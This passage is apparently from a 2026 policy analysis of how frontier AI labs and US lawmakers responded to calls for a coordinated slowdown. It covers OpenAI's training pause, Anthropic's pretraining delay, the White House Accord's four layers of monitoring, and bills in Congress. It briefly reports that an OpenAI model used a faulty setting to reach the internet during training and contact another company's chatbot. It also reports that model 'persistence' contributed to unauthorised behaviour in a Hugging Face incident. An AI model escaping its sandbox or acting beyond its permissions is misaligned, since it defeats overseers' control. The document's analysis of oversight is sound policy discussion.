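The timing of these steps is weak evidence that the legislators' call caused them. People in the industry had already asked for a coordinated slowdown. In June, the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, urged the major labs to consider a joint pause, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. OpenAI had also paused some of its training in August. Press accounts from September suggest other causes too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the executives' agreement followed Jacob Coxon's resignation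 from Anthropic. The legislators may have added to the pressure, but nobody appears to have said so publicly.

### Support for slowing down together

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised the idea of a joint pause eight days after the legislators did. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, though consensus might be hard to reach. Siddiqui linked this to warnings from former researchers, resignations and disclosures about rogue agents. OpenAI was also short of computing power because so many people were using Astra, and it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A pause in training might have freed some chips for those customers, so OpenAI may have had both safety and commercial reasons to want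 one.

Amodei published the first pacing essay the next day, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly backed versions of its proposal. White found in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world were much more divided than the developers. Altman also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. A lab can adopt its own safeguards without either, but a joint limit on development would still raise the antitrust problem.

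According to Chris Lehane, OpenAI had been in contact with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks by mid-September, so the talks probably began before the legislators' call. The three companies have not published any agreed limits. What they discussed is not public, and "working on AI risks" could mean only that they exchanged warnings about new kinds of attack.

ABC News said the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown were competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump. The two leading companies responded differently to pressure from investors. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

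### OpenAI stops for eleven days

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in September after another security failure. The company disclosed that on 20 September, one of its advanced models used a faulty setting to get onto the internet during training. The model was supposed to have no internet access, and it used the connection to reach another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

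OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models now practised on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. OpenAI appears to have announced the restart only about three weeks later, in late October. A rival that had stopped training in response to OpenAI's pause would not have known when it could start again.

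Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier doubted that such a step was worth the trouble for a company that took it alone. But both labs adopted a similar precaution within weeks, with no known agreement between them. Antitrust law allows this kind of parallel action. The episode suggests that labs can match each other's safeguards without a pact, but it is much less certain that they would match each other's limits on speed, which require a greater sacrifice and are harder for a rival to see.

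On 28 September, OpenAI also said it was delaying the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

Whether a delayed release counts as pacing depends on the definition. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites both the training pause and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of "pacing the development and release of our models". ChinaTalk's narrower definition excludes release delays, because capabilities can keep growing inside the lab. That definition fits the legislators' request better, since they were worried about the race to build more capable systems. Under it, OpenAI's only clear contribution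 after their call was the training pause of about eleven days.

### Anthropic waits until January

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the key paragraph, in which Amodei wrote that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. WPXI reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

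This step was more deliberate than OpenAI's because Anthropic had no recent breach to repair. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader replying to StanislavKrym thought the headline understated what the company was doing, which also included moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

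The delay is small, though, compared with the speed of development. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, even if the company had stopped all development for six weeks, it would still have made about 1.8 times as much progress over a year as at the old speed. In fact, it delayed only one stage of training for one model, and its researchers could keep improving existing models in the meantime.

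Outsiders also have little evidence that Anthropic delayed pretraining. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The best evidence is the prospectus that Anthropic filed for its share sale on 26 October, which mentioned a delay of "more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even the blog's author believed that the company had moved something. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. They could confirm the dates if the company lets them publish their findings.

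Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that slowing down costs a company nothing, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, and Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

Alongside the delay, Anthropic began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Amodei wants a law that would make every lab wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he proposes for all labs. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition discourages slowing down, even at a company that says it wants to.

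The two companies' pauses did not overlap. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and OpenAI had been training again for weeks when Anthropic's delay began. Each company put itself at a disadvantage by pausing while the other carried on, the situation the legislators had sought to avoid by asking for coordination.

### The White House Accord

On 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". On 29 September, he and the leaders of six companies signed an AI safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general.

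The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* says Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) later named Altman instead, but Altman was due to speak at a conference in San Francisco that day, so Brockman is more likely to have signed.

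Each company promised four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
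4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord goes further than the three state laws in one respect, because its first layer also applies during training, while the laws' public reports cover only new models that a company makes available to outsiders. The way OpenAI ran its July tests would clearly have fallen short of the accord.

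The accord does not limit how fast companies may develop AI or penalize them for breaking their promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed that it also does not set up a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing. Companies can therefore hire different auditors, who may apply different standards, whereas a pact would need a common set of auditors for rivals to trust the results.

The accord set no limits, which probably made it easier to sign for companies that did not want a slowdown, such as Mark Zuckerberg's Meta. Zuckerberg called it a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in each lab's technology, in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

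The part closest to the legislators' request is a promise to meet regularly and set safety standards and best practices. These meetings could in principle lead to talks about pace, but any limits agreed there could still be challenged under antitrust law.

On 3 December the administration added deadlines. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. According to Reuters, the companies must also set up internal safety teams by then, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies have four weeks to choose from a very small pool of qualified auditors, and must do so a month before the deadline for the standards on the controls those auditors will examine.

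### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three broad proposals for frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues write that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a marked change from the summer's bills.

The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the mildest. It relies on independent verification organisations to assess models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, also uses such organisations but would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, which could delay products considerably. This requirement would not by itself stop a lab from training a model or using it for its own research.

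Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of development. The discussion draft would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit what goes into developing a model, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally, so the draft would also cover research models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

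The draft lets CAISI impose such limits but does not set any itself. CAISI would still have to decide how to measure growth in capabilities and how much growth to allow, and nobody has settled either question.

The draft's other weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, half a year after the first audit duties in Illinois. Amodei has warned of a dangerous swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months, and a lawmaker who takes that warning seriously cannot be content with an 18-month wait.

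Other bills go further in one respect. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. Either limit would probably have kept it from applying to the Hugging Face incident, even though Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

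### Against the legislators' request

The table measures the main developments of the autumn against the four things that Bores and colleagues asked for.

| | Does it slow development? | Did the labs negotiate it jointly? | Can outsiders verify it? | Does it end on a safety condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | They signed it together, but how they settled the terms is not public | Partly; each company's auditor checks its controls | No, it sets no end |
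| OpenAI's training pause | Yes, for about eleven days | No | No public outside check | Yes, but OpenAI judged when it was met |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Yes, one stage of one model's training, for at least six weeks | No | Barely; the prospectus mentions it | Yes, but Anthropic judges when it is met |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Only if the government blocks a model | No, Congress would impose it | Yes, through verification organisations | No binding safety standards |
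| MONITOR Act | It could delay releases | No, Congress would impose it | Yes, through verification organisations | Each release waits for approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, if CAISI sets limits | No, Congress would impose it | Yes, through government evaluators | Models must meet government safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the legislators wanted, although it fails the test of joint negotiation. That test matters less than the others, because the purpose of negotiating was to hold all the rivals back at once. A statute does this without their consent and avoids the antitrust problem. But in December the act was still a draft with one Republican sponsor, while the companies' pauses had already happened.

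### Promises or rules

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to their speed. Six companies signed the accord 26 days after the legislators' call, and OpenAI stopped training without waiting for a regulator to investigate. Companies can also adapt a voluntary standard quickly when a new kind of failure appears.

Some supporters add that public promises are more enforceable than they look, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A lab that advertised outside audits but had never hired an auditor might well face such a case. The argument is weaker for the accord's other promises. It would be hard to prove that a company's internal controls were not "robust". A lab could also abandon a promise openly, which would deceive nobody. The commission answers to a president who, the Associated Press reported, has encouraged the industry to practise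 "self-policing". The commission could fine or sue a company for a misleading statement, but that would not slow down a training run.

Critics object mainly that nobody can make a company keep its word. "No industry gets to police itself," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, in the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would add civil penalties. Senator Schiff had made a similar point in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), a day after Amodei's first essay. He called independent monitors inside the labs one of the most promising ideas, but wanted a law to require them of every company, not just those that volunteer.

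Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits of all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If so, promises that seem adequate for today's models may not be enough for the next ones. At a 3 December hearing about Nvidia, one of the accord's signatories, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that technology executives cannot be trusted to police themselves. The hearing concerned chips that may have reached China, not the safety of models, so it is more relevant to Nvidia than to the accord.

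The critics have the better case on pacing. OpenAI and Anthropic showed that a lab will pause for a while when it sees an internal problem, which is useful while Congress deliberates. But neither company accepted a limit that someone else could enforce, and neither paused long enough to lose its competitive position. The accord gives companies no reason to trust that their rivals are also waiting, which a longer slowdown would require.

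In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Hashim (2026) found in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that, under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The bill would also have displaced the signers' three state laws, and it did not cover pacing. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, said that some ideas, including those in Amodei's essay, were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy.

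Six weeks later, Amodei proposed that the law block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such checkpoints are more workable than the legislators' comparison of two speeds. The proposal is also much stronger than anything Anthropic put in its draft bill.

### The five signers afterwards

None of the five legislators appears to have discussed the MAP Framework publicly again. Alex Bores, the most active of them on the subject, moved towards binding rules. He signed the coalition letter for mandatory audits in September and criticised Anthropic's draft bill in an October post, which Hashim linked to as an example of AI safety advocates' objections.

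Scott Wiener will be able to vote on the federal proposals as a member of the House from January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats there and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is a comfortable majority in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

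Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and many of their candidates had promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance. It is unclear whether they will also take up the pace of AI development, which California, New York and Illinois have so far stopped short of doing.
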